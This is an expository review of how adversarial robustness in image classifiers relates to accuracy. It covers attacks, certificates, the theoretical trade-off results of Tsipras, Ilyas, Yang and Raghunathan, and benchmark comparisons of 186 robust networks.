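# How the adversarial robustness of neural networks relates to their accuracy, generalisation and other safety properties

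## What robustness, accuracy and the relations between them mean

A neural network is adversarially robust if small, deliberately chosen changes to its input do not change its answer. Most research on this property is on image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label such as "panda", and the field's vocabulary comes from that work.

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel. Layers of simple arithmetic turn the list into one score per label, then turn the scores into percentages, which serve as the network's confidence in each label. The classifier outputs the label with the highest percentage. Every possible picture gets a label, so the classifier divides the space of all pictures into regions, and the surface where two regions meet is its *decision boundary*. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism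 in the Face of Adversity*, treat adversarial robustness as a question about the geometry of this boundary, where an attacker starts from a picture and looks for a short path across the boundary.

Training sets the network's *weights*, the numbers inside its layers. A developer runs labelled pictures (the training data) through the network and computes a *loss*, which is large when the network assigns low confidence to the right label. The developer shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The developer then tests the network on pictures held back from training (the test data). The network's *accuracy* is the share of unmodified test pictures it labels correctly, and its *generalisation gap* is the difference between its performance on the training data and on new data from the same source.

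A network can be accurate and generalise well, yet still be easy to fool. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It made no errors on its training data and 1.64% errors on the test data, a generalisation gap of 1.64 percentage points. They then searched for the smallest changes that would make the network misread its training digits. Changes with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on those digits to zero, while random noise of nearly twice that size caused no errors. They called the altered inputs *adversarial examples* and also found them in large photograph classifiers, where altered pictures of unrelated things were all classified as "ostrich". Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, recount that security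 researchers had found the same weakness independently, when Battista Biggio and colleagues evaded neural networks and older kinds of classifier by treating evasion as a minimisation problem.

The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The network classified the original photograph as "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change that a person cannot see, it classified the photograph as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The radiology review *Convolutional neural networks* reprints the example with these figures.

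The attacker uses calculus to find whether raising or lowering each number in the picture increases the loss, then moves every number in that direction by the same tiny amount. For the panda, that amount was .007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such a small change is enough using a score that is a weighted sum of n inputs. If the weights have an average size of m, then moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by ε × m × n. The change in the score therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε, and a photograph has a great many inputs. Random noise mostly cancels out in such a sum.

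### Budgets and robust accuracy

An attacker who may change a picture without limit can replace the panda with a gibbon, so a measure of robustness needs a limit on the change. The *perturbation budget*, ε, is the largest change allowed, in a stated measure of distance. The two most common measures are ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ distance between two pictures is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

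*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses fixed budgets. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, these are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Under the ℓ∞ budget, an attacker may shift all of them by about 0.031, which adds up to an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Under the ℓ2 budget, an attacker may change a single number by 0.5, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ budget permits. Each budget allows changes that the other forbids, so a robustness figure means little without both the distance measure and the size of the budget. Researchers choose these limits so that no permitted change should alter the picture's true label.

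*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every change within the budget. The exact figure is hard to compute because it covers every such change. Croce and colleagues point out that computing it is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning roughly that no known method stays practical as the problem grows. Researchers therefore nearly always publish an upper or lower bound.

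### Attacks and certificates

An *attack* is a search for an adversarial example within the budget. Finding one shows that the network is not robust on that input, but an attack can miss examples that a better search would find. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at the picture, or at a random point within the budget around it. It then changes each pixel value by a small amount in the direction that raises the loss, brings any value outside the budget back within it, and repeats these two steps.

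The choice of attack can greatly change a network's measured robustness. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10 that had an accuracy of 84.92%, then tested it against several attacks with the same budget. It still labelled more than 81% of the pictures correctly under two of the attacks, but only 61.38% under DeepFool, 56.61% under PGD with 20 steps and 56.43% under PGD with 1,000 steps. Its robust accuracy was therefore at most 56.43%, the lowest of these results. An evaluator who had used only the first two attacks would have overstated it by about 25 points.

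RobustBench guards against this with AutoAttack, which runs four different attacks in sequence, each on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, combines different attacks because a particular attack can fail dramatically on some classifiers while another works well. One cause of such failures is *gradient masking*. A defence can flatten the network's output so that tiny changes have no visible effect on the loss, and the attacker can no longer tell how to change the picture. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) explains that this gives no protection, because the misclassified pictures still exist and an attacker can find many of them by attacking a substitute network and using the same pictures against the original.

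A *certificate* bounds robust accuracy from the other side. It is a proof that the answer at a given input cannot change within a stated budget. A *verifier* is a program that looks for such proofs; a complete verifier returns a counterexample wherever robustness fails. The share of test inputs that are both correctly labelled and certified is the *certified accuracy*, and robust accuracy cannot be lower than that. (A certificate by itself shows that an answer is stable, which a wrong answer can be too.)

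Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are sometimes close. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of training methods designed to make certification easy, includes a CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of 67.49%. At a budget of 2/255, its certified accuracy is 55.99% and its accuracy under attack is 56.10%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.11 points. The same benchmark includes an MNIST network, trained against PGD attacks, with 98.97% accuracy under attack but a certified accuracy of about zero. The verifier had 1,000 seconds per picture and certified none of the first ten. The network may well be very robust, but no one has proved it. Brau and colleagues stress that being robust and being certifiable are logically independent. Their opposite example is a simple linear classifier, which takes very little computation to certify because a formula gives an input's distance from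 the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

### Two kinds of error

Robust accuracy can never exceed accuracy, because leaving the picture alone is one of the things the budget allows. Zhang and colleagues put the relation as an identity:

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

Robust error is the share of inputs on which some change within the budget produces a wrong answer. It is the sum of ordinary error and boundary error. Ordinary error covers inputs the classifier gets wrong without any change. Boundary error covers inputs it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an allowed change to move them across.

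Their network labelled 8,492 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, and 5,643 of those remained correct under the strongest PGD attack. The ordinary error was therefore 15.08% (1,508 pictures), and the boundary error was 28.49% (the 2,849 pictures labelled correctly until they were attacked). Together they give a total error under attack of 43.57%. The ordinary error is exact for this test set, but the boundary error is a minimum, because a stronger attack could make the network mislabel more pictures.

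Both ordinary error and boundary error have fallen since then. The most robust CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has an accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%, which leaves 6.4% ordinary error and 18.32% boundary error.

The identity also explains why some studies divide robust accuracy by accuracy. A network that labels only 30% of pictures correctly cannot have a robust accuracy above 30%, however stable its answers are. Comparing raw robust accuracy across networks therefore partly compares their accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), a study of 326 classifiers, uses the ratio for this reason. The ratio is the share of correct answers that stay correct under the attack, which is 66% for the network of Zhang and colleagues and 80% for the one in *VanillaBench*.

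However, the ratio of robust accuracy to accuracy can be high even for a network that classifies poorly. Zhang and colleagues list two earlier defences under the same 20-step attack. One network had 87.30% accuracy and 47.04% robust accuracy, and the other had 27.07% and 23.54%. The first has twice the robust accuracy, but the second has the higher ratio, 87% against 54%, although it mislabels nearly three in four unattacked images. A classifier that gave every image the same label would have a ratio of 100%. A study's findings can therefore depend on which of the two measures it uses.

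### Training against an attacker

*Adversarial training* is the main method for making a network robust. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its usual form, a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

minimise over the weights θ: the average over examples (x, y) of [ the maximum, over all changes δ within the budget, of the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

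Here x is a picture and y its correct label. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the change to x that raises the loss most while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimum is the developer's problem of finding weights that keep the loss low even under the worst change. In practice, the developer alternates between the two, running PGD on each picture in a training batch against the current network, then adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures, which keep their original labels. The attack has to start afresh for the next batch because the adjustment has moved the boundary. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, each attack took ten steps of 0.007 within a budget of 0.031, and they reported that adversarial training usually takes more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

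PGD finds a bad change to the input, but not necessarily the worst one. As Brau and colleagues note, training on these changes therefore minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss and doesn't guarantee robustness. Attacks and verifiers are still needed to assess how robust the trained network is.

Early experiments suggested that adversarial training could also improve ordinary accuracy, but on photographs robust classifiers have mostly been less accurate than standard ones. Szegedy and colleagues mixed adversarial examples into the training of a small MNIST network and got its test error below 1.2%, against 1.6% with a standard method of reducing overfitting and about 1.3% with a better one. Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training to cut one network's test error from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.782%. Error on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to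 17.9%. The gain in ordinary accuracy was small, however, and the result was not statistically better than the 0.79% that a rival method had reached without adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues also warned that if a network already struggles to fit its training data, adversarial training would only make that worse. On photographs, Bunzel could match 184 robust classifiers with a standard network of the same or a similar design, and all but two were less accurate than their match.

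### Three meanings of "related"

"Robustness is related to accuracy" can mean that one implies the other, that training for one changes the other, or that the two are correlated across existing models. People easily confuse these claims, but each needs a different kind of evidence.

A robust accuracy of 75% implies an accuracy of at least 75%, because robust accuracy by definition counts only correct predictions. Stability alone does not imply accuracy, since a classifier that always answers "cat" is stable but wrong on every image of anything else. High accuracy does not guarantee robustness either. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with an older defence that reached 95.34% accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, and one such counterexample is enough to disprove the guarantee, however many networks have both properties.

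A claim about the effect of training is causal, so it needs a comparison in which little else differs, with the same network design and data used with and without adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues ran a well-controlled comparison of this kind. Their training method has a parameter that sets how much weight robustness gets, and they trained one network design on CIFAR-10 at ten settings. From the lowest setting to the highest, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 26.53% to 50.64% and accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%. On MNIST, raising the same parameter lowered accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point. Even a well-controlled result therefore holds for a particular task and range of settings, and the size of the effect can differ greatly on another data set.

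Testing whether two properties go together across models requires a large and varied collection of models, all measured in the same way. The usual tool is *rank correlation*, which ranks the models by each property and compares the two rankings. Spearman's ρ is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if a model's place in one is of little use in predicting its place in the other.

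These answers can be opposite without contradicting each other. Across the ten settings of the dial, every gain in robust accuracy came with a loss of accuracy, so ρ is −1. The top three CIFAR-10 entries on the 2021 RobustBench leaderboard had accuracies of 92.23%, 91.10% and 88.50%, and robust accuracies of 66.56%, 65.87% and 64.58%. The two orders agree, so ρ is 1. We can't generalise from three hand-picked networks, but these orders agree because the first two networks had extra training data and the third did not. Croce and colleagues observe that extra data gives a clear advantage on both measures. A common cause can make two properties rise together across a collection of networks, even if training for one property, with everything else fixed, lowers the other.

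Such an association is useful for choosing among finished models, whatever its cause, provided those models resemble the ones in the study. Someone about to retrain a model can't rely on it and needs the controlled comparison. In either case, a guarantee about a particular model requires a proof.

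## A constructed data set on which robustness costs accuracy

Robust image classifiers are usually less accurate than standard ones. Better training methods could remove this loss if current methods cause it, but not if the data do. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the data can be the cause. They constructed a data set simple enough for them to calculate what any classifier could achieve on it, and showed that no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on that data set.

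Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numbers from which to predict it. The first number, x₁, is a strong feature that equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d numbers are weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the strong feature gives the right label 95% of the time, while the sign of a single weak feature gives it only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features is far more reliable, because independent noise mostly cancels. Its mean is 0.03y and its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so the mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side. A classifier that outputs the sign of the average is therefore right 99.87% of the time.

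An attacker can now change every number by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 (an ℓ∞ budget). The attacker subtracts 0.06y from each weak feature, which is small compared with the feature's standard deviation of 1. The mean of the average moves from 0.03y to −0.03y, three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and accuracy falls to 0.13%. The attacker can only move the strong feature from 1 to 0.94, or from −1 to −0.94, which doesn't change its sign, so a classifier that uses only the sign of x₁ is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

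Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't help much. The most accurate classifier possible on this data weighs each feature by how much it changes the odds. It reaches 99.95% accuracy, but the same attack reduces that to about 0.6%.

### Why no classifier escapes

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, however complex. If its accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against an attacker with ε ≥ 2η is at most

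δ × p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 99% accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% accuracy at most 76%.

The multiplier comes from how often the strong and weak features conflict. Without an attack, the weak features as a group fit the true label, so they conflict with the strong feature only in the 5% of examples where the strong feature is wrong. Under attack, the weak features have exactly the distribution that belongs to the opposite label. They now conflict with the strong feature in the 95% of examples where it is right. The classifier has no way to tell an attacked example from a natural conflict, so it must treat both alike. Suppose it follows the strong feature in a share B of conflicts. This costs 0.05B in accuracy and gains 0.95B in robust accuracy, which is 19 times as much. A classifier that gives up no more than δ of accuracy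 can therefore gain no more than 19δ. (It could also output the label that both kinds of feature count against, but that costs far more accuracy than it gains in robustness.)

The limit is exact at one end, δ = 0.05, where it allows 95% robust accuracy and the classifier that uses only x₁ achieves it. More training data would not change these results, because the argument concerns the distribution itself. But the argument does need the strong feature to be imperfect. If p were 1, the sign of x₁ would be a perfectly accurate and robust classifier.

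Tsipras and colleagues proved that ordinary training leads to the fragile solution for a standard kind of linear classifier when the weak features are slightly stronger (η of at least 0.04 when d is 10,000). Minimising the ordinary loss gives more than 99% accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. If the loss under attack is minimised instead, the classifier ignores the weak features and has both accuracies equal to p.

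"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" reports a similar pattern in real data, using linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Each pixel is a feature, and some pixels correlate with the label much more strongly than others. The standard classifier gave weight even to very weakly correlated pixels, while the adversarially trained one gave none to pixels whose correlation was below a threshold that depended on how much the attacker could change each pixel. In another experiment, classifiers were trained in the ordinary way on only the most strongly correlated pixels, and including weaker ones raised accuracy but lowered robustness.

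### Predictive but fragile features in photographs

The features in a photograph aren't labelled as strong or weak, so researchers need an indirect experiment to find out whether networks rely on fragile ones. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) call a feature useful if it correlates with the true label, and non-robust if an attacker can destroy or reverse that correlation within the budget. They built training sets in which only non-robust features should predict the true label.

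Ilyas et al. (2019) started with a standard network trained on CIFAR-10. For each training picture, they chose a target class and ran 100 steps of PGD, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to make the network classify the picture as the target. They then labelled the altered picture with the target class. To a person, the altered pictures look ordinary but have the wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "ship". In one version of the data set, they chose each target at random. In the other, they always used the next class in the list, so every picture of a given class received the same wrong label. They trained a new network from scratch on each version and tested it on unaltered pictures with their true labels. They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad animal classes, using an ℓ2 budget of 3.

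| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing at random on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. The second version is stronger evidence because its labels are consistently wrong for the visible content of the pictures. A network that had learned to recognise dogs from that content would have given every test dog the label of the next class and scored close to zero. The new network must therefore have learned from the tiny alterations, and what it learned also held for unaltered pictures.

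A control experiment supports this reading. When Ilyas and colleagues made the alterations with an adversarially trained network instead, the new networks scored only 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with the next class as the target. The network trained on next-class targets had learned the visible content, and gave 65.5% of test pictures the label of the next class. The 25.2% is above chance, which suggests that some visible information leaks into the random version. That leak can't explain the 43.7%, because visible information would have lowered that score.

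They also rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training pictures to keep, as far as possible, only the features that a robust network uses, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. It had 85.4% accuracy and 21.85% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with 95.25% and zero for a network trained on the original pictures. Changing the data alone therefore produced some robustness, with no attacker in the new network's training.

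These results make the weak features of the constructed data set look realistic. Photographs contain patterns that people don't notice, that predict the label, and that a small change can reverse. Training a network only for accuracy doesn't discourage it from using them. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), several research groups examined the findings in the online journal *Distill*, and even the initially sceptical ones replicated and extended them. One participant, Preetum Nakkiran, showed that the findings don't cover all adversarial examples, because some are simply errors. He constructed adversarial examples that exploit no useful feature, and a network trained on those doesn't learn to classify ordinary pictures.

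Giving up fragile features lowers accuracy only if the robust features aren't enough to achieve the same accuracy alone. In the constructed data set they aren't, because the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues give a two-feature example in which ordinary training finds a fragile classifier, although a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust one exists. The experiment on the constructed data set therefore doesn't show that robustness must lower accuracy on photographs.

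### How far apart the classes are

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that image data differ from this constructed data set. They searched each of four data sets for the two closest pictures with different labels, measured by ℓ∞ distance.

| Data set | Closest pair between test and training sets | Closest pair within the training set | Usual budget ε |
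|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, these distances exclude a handful of very noisy pictures and duplicates with conflicting labels. Every distance is more than twice the attacker's budget, so the attacker can't move two pictures of different classes to the same point.

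Yang and colleagues then proved that a perfect classifier exists if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose every possible picture of one class is at least 2r from every possible picture of any other, and the classifier assigns each input to the class of the nearest possible picture. If an attacker moves a cat picture by less than r, the result is still less than r from a cat picture and more than r from any picture of another class, so the classifier still answers "cat". It therefore has 100% accuracy and 100% robust accuracy for any budget below r. If the CIFAR-10 distances held for all possible pictures, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual budget. They conclude that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic and attribute it to current training methods.

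The theorem is about all possible pictures, but the measurements cover only those in the data sets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that close pairs must be rare if none turn up in the test sets. But the constructed data set would pass the same test. Among 50,000 examples drawn from it with d = 10,000, the closest two with opposite labels would almost certainly lie more than 4 apart in ℓ∞, compared with 0.12 for twice the attacker's budget, because at least one of the 10,000 noisy features nearly always differs by more than 4. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues still holds for the distribution, even though the examples look very well separated. Close pairs in the image sets would have been strong evidence of an unavoidable trade-off, but their absence is much weaker evidence against one, because random noise spreads examples out in thousands of dimensions whether or not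 the classes overlap.

A classifier may exist but be hard to learn. The nearest-class rule requires the distance to every possible cat picture, including those that no one has taken. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves that the number of examples needed to learn a robust linear classifier can grow with the number of features, even on well-separated data where the number needed for ordinary learning does not. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise well.

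### A loss that comes from limited data

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how limited data can produce a trade-off even when a perfect robust predictor exists. Adding altered copies of the training examples can lower accuracy even though every copy is assumed to have the correct label, and so gives the learner more true information.

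In their simplest example, a model predicts a number from three inputs, a, b and c. The true rule is a + c, so the correct weights are (1, 0, 1). The training set has a single example, (0, 0, 1), with the correct answer 1. Many sets of weights fit it, and the learner takes the smallest (the lowest sum of squares), which is (0, 0, 1). Only the weight on a is wrong, too low by 1. When an altered copy, (1, 1, 0), whose correct answer is also 1, is added to the training set, the smallest weights that fit both examples are (½, ½, 1). The weight on a is now too low by only ½, but the weight on b, which was correct, is too high by ½. If b varies much more than a in new data, the new mistake matters more than the improvement. With variances of 1 for a and 10 for b, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75.

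The harm occurs because the learning method favours small weights, so it spreads the correction equally over a and b although b matters more for the error. The harm disappears once the training examples are varied enough to determine every weight. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the accuracy gap between adversarial and standard training on CIFAR-10 shrank as they added labelled images, as we would expect from this explanation.

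Their remedy, *robust self-training*, uses unlabelled pictures. A developer trains a standard network on the labelled pictures, uses it to label the others, then trains a second network adversarially on both sets. Training on these labels keeps the second network's predictions close to the standard network's on ordinary pictures, where the standard network is accurate. For linear prediction without noise, and with unlimited unlabelled data, they proved that the second predictor is at least as accurate as the first and loses no accuracy under attack. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), an earlier paper, demonstrates the loss of accuracy with a staircase-shaped function and reports that self-training removes most of it.

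On CIFAR-10 they added 500,000 unlabelled images and used an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. With PGD-based adversarial training, accuracy rose from 87.3% to 91.8%, and accuracy under attack rose from 45.8% to 58.5%. With the training method of Zhang and colleagues, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 89.7%, and accuracy under attack rose from 55.4% to 63.1%. But standard training reached 95.2% without the extra images and 96.4% with them, so the more accurate of the two robust networks was still 4.6 points below a standard one trained on the same data. Limited data seems to explain a good part of the loss, but these results don't show whether it explains the rest.

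The effect of robust training on accuracy also depends on the type of change the network is trained to withstand. For rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts of the picture, robust training did not reduce accuracy even without self-training (95.0%, against 94.6% for standard training), and self-training raised it to 95.8%.

### How far the decision boundary moves

*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, October 2026) measures the loss in a different way. It compares two ideal classifiers for problems with two classes. The *Bayes classifier* gives each input its more probable label, so no classifier is more accurate. The other has the lowest possible robust error for a budget ε. Each divides the input space into two regions. The paper measures how far apart these divisions are by the largest distance from any point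 in one classifier's region to the nearest point in the other's, within a bounded part of the space.

This distance is at most a constant times √ε if the Bayes boundary can have corners, and at most a constant times ε if it is smooth. Examples in the paper indicate that neither rate can be improved in general. The robust classifier therefore approaches the most accurate one as ε shrinks to zero. The proof requires that the density of each class varies continuously, that the more probable label changes clearly at the boundary, and that the classifier can take any shape.

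Moving the boundary a small distance can still reduce accuracy a lot. If the averaging classifier from the constructed data set outputs +1 only when the average exceeds 0.03 instead of 0, its boundary moves by 0.03 in ℓ∞, half the attacker's budget. Its accuracy falls from 99.87% to 75%, because half of the positive examples are now on the wrong side. In high dimensions, many examples can lie close to the boundary, so the bound of Morris and colleagues doesn't by itself guarantee that the loss of accuracy is small.

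The constant in the bound also depends on the data and typically grows with the number of dimensions. A second theorem covers finite training sets, but the number of examples it requires grows at least as fast as (1/ε) to the power 1.5d. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and ε = 0.031, that is a 1 followed by nearly 7,000 zeros. The results apply as budgets shrink and data become plentiful, so we can infer little from them about a network trained on 50,000 pictures.

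### Why the results are compatible

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear classifiers and contrast it with their own, which allows classifiers of any shape. Using a richer classifier would therefore not avoid the loss of accuracy. Richness does matter for another result they cite, Nakkiran's proof of a trade-off for linear classifiers only. The results of Tsipras and Morris are compatible because they concern different data and different attack budgets. The strong feature in the constructed data takes only two values, so it has no continuous density. The theorem also assumes an attack budget of at least twice η, whereas the bound of Morris and colleagues has an unspecified constant and is informative only when the budget is small enough.

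That budget is large enough to change which label is more probable. Suppose the true label and the strong feature are both +1, and the attack has moved the average of the weak features to −0.03. Anyone who knew the distribution and saw only these numbers would put the odds at about 3.5 million to one that the label was −1. Robust accuracy still counts a prediction of −1 as an error, because the label was +1 before the attack.

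Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, warns that loose definitions of robustness can make compatible claims look contradictory. One can compare a classifier's answer on an altered input with the original input's true label, the classifier's answer on the original input, or the altered input's true label. On the constructed data, the most accurate classifier scores about 0.6% by the first comparison. It would score 100% by the third if the true label of an altered input means its more probable label.

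Raghunathan and colleagues rule out such attacks by assuming that the altered input has the same label probabilities as the original. Yang and colleagues' separation assumption also rules them out for budgets below r. When no permitted change alters the more probable label, the Bayes classifier gives the same answer before and after the attack, so the most accurate classifier is also robust. Any loss of accuracy in practice must then come from too little data, too simple a classifier or a poor training method.

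The main disagreement is over whether photographs meet this condition. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that they do, because a person can recognise the pictures and can't see the permitted changes, and is therefore an accurate and robust classifier. Tsipras and colleagues had already pointed out that people are less accurate than the best networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. On that view, a person is like the classifier that uses only x₁, which is robust but doesn't reach the highest possible accuracy. The mislabelled-picture experiment gives this view some support, because it showed that some fragile features predict the label well.

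The effect of more data could help decide between the two accounts, but measurements so far differ. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training sometimes helped accuracy when training pictures were few and hurt it when they were plentiful, whereas Raghunathan and colleagues found a gap that shrank with more data. Both patterns can be parts of the same curve. Min and colleagues (2020) proved for a simple model that against a weak attacker the gap first grows with more data and then closes, while against an attacker strong enough to change the true answer it never closes. A shrinking gap on CIFAR-10 therefore favours the limited-data account, but the gap would have to shrink to zero to rule out a permanent loss.

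## What adversarial training costs in accuracy: 186 image classifiers

Early studies examined whether the most accurate standard networks were also the hardest to fool. Two of them tested well-known classifiers on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and reached opposite conclusions.

In *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) compared eight networks, from AlexNet (57% accuracy) to ResNet-152 (75%). They took 10,000 photographs that all eight classified correctly, computed a direction in which to change each one, and moved it in that direction until the network's answer changed. The more accurate networks generally required larger changes. For one photograph of a tiger shark, an attack fooled the older VGG-16 network by changing pixel values by at most 1 step out of 255, but fooling ResNet-152 took changes of up to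 9 steps.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, tested 18 networks and concluded that accuracy had come at the expense of robustness. AlexNet was the most robust, and NASNet, the most accurate at 82.7%, was much easier to fool. They fitted a formula for the typical size of the smallest change that makes a network give a chosen wrong answer:

smallest ℓ∞ change = 0.062 + 0.029 × ln(error rate)

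This gives about 0.038 for AlexNet and 0.011 for NASNet. Each halving of the error rate reduces the change needed by 0.02.

The difference in attacks probably explains much of the disagreement. Rozsa and colleagues computed one direction at the original photograph and followed it, which can miss a much shorter path to the decision boundary. Su and colleagues used attacks that recompute the direction at every step, and searched for the smallest change that worked. These attacks succeeded almost every time, whereas a one-step attack aimed at a chosen class succeeded in less than 3% of attempts. The distances Su and colleagues measured are therefore more trustworthy.

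Their formula is weaker evidence than it looks, because they fitted it to only six of the 18 networks. They chose those six because no other network was both more accurate and more robust. In any such group, a more accurate network has to be less robust, or it would beat another member on both measures. The other twelve include a small MobileNet with only 59.1% accuracy that is among the easiest to fool. Within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, deeper networks were slightly more robust in ℓ∞. Both studies covered only standard networks, so neither could measure how much adversarial training reduces accuracy.

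### Robust networks beside standard ones

RobustBench lists the accuracy and robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks, but not how accurate they would have been with ordinary training. In *VanillaBench* (July 2026), Bunzel added this comparison for all 186 adversarially trained networks on the leaderboard, which date from 2018 to 2024. They cover four settings, two using CIFAR-10, one using CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes), and one using ImageNet.

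The size of the loss depends on which standard network the robust one is compared with. Bunzel compared each robust network with the most accurate network on Papers with Code, a public record of published results, and with a standard network of the same design. If no one had published a figure for that design, Bunzel used a related one. The gaps below are averages in percentage points.

| Setting | Robust networks | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best standard network | Gap to matched network | Gap for exact matches only |
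|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 (9 networks) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 (41 networks) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 (30 networks) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 (10 networks) |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a standard network of matching design mislabels about 5 pictures in 100, and the average robust network mislabels 12 or 13, but robust accuracy rises from about zero to 53%. The robust network therefore gives more correct answers overall only when an attacker alters more than about one picture in eight. If mistakes under attack do more harm than ordinary ones, the robust network can be the better choice even when attacks are somewhat rarer than that.

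The most robust networks lose less accuracy than the average robust network. The next table covers the ten networks with the highest robust accuracy in each setting. Its last two columns compare them with standard networks that Papers with Code lists as using no extra training data.

| Setting | Accuracy of the ten most robust | Gap to best standard network | Gap to median standard network |
|---|---|---|---|
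| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 93.80% | −5.70 | −4.90 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.65% | −5.85 | −5.05 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 77.94% | −13.06 | −4.56 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 74.87% | −21.21 | −15.13 |

In every setting, these ten are also 2 to 8 points more accurate than the average robust network. Among adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones therefore tend to be more accurate, probably because better designs, larger networks and more data improve both.

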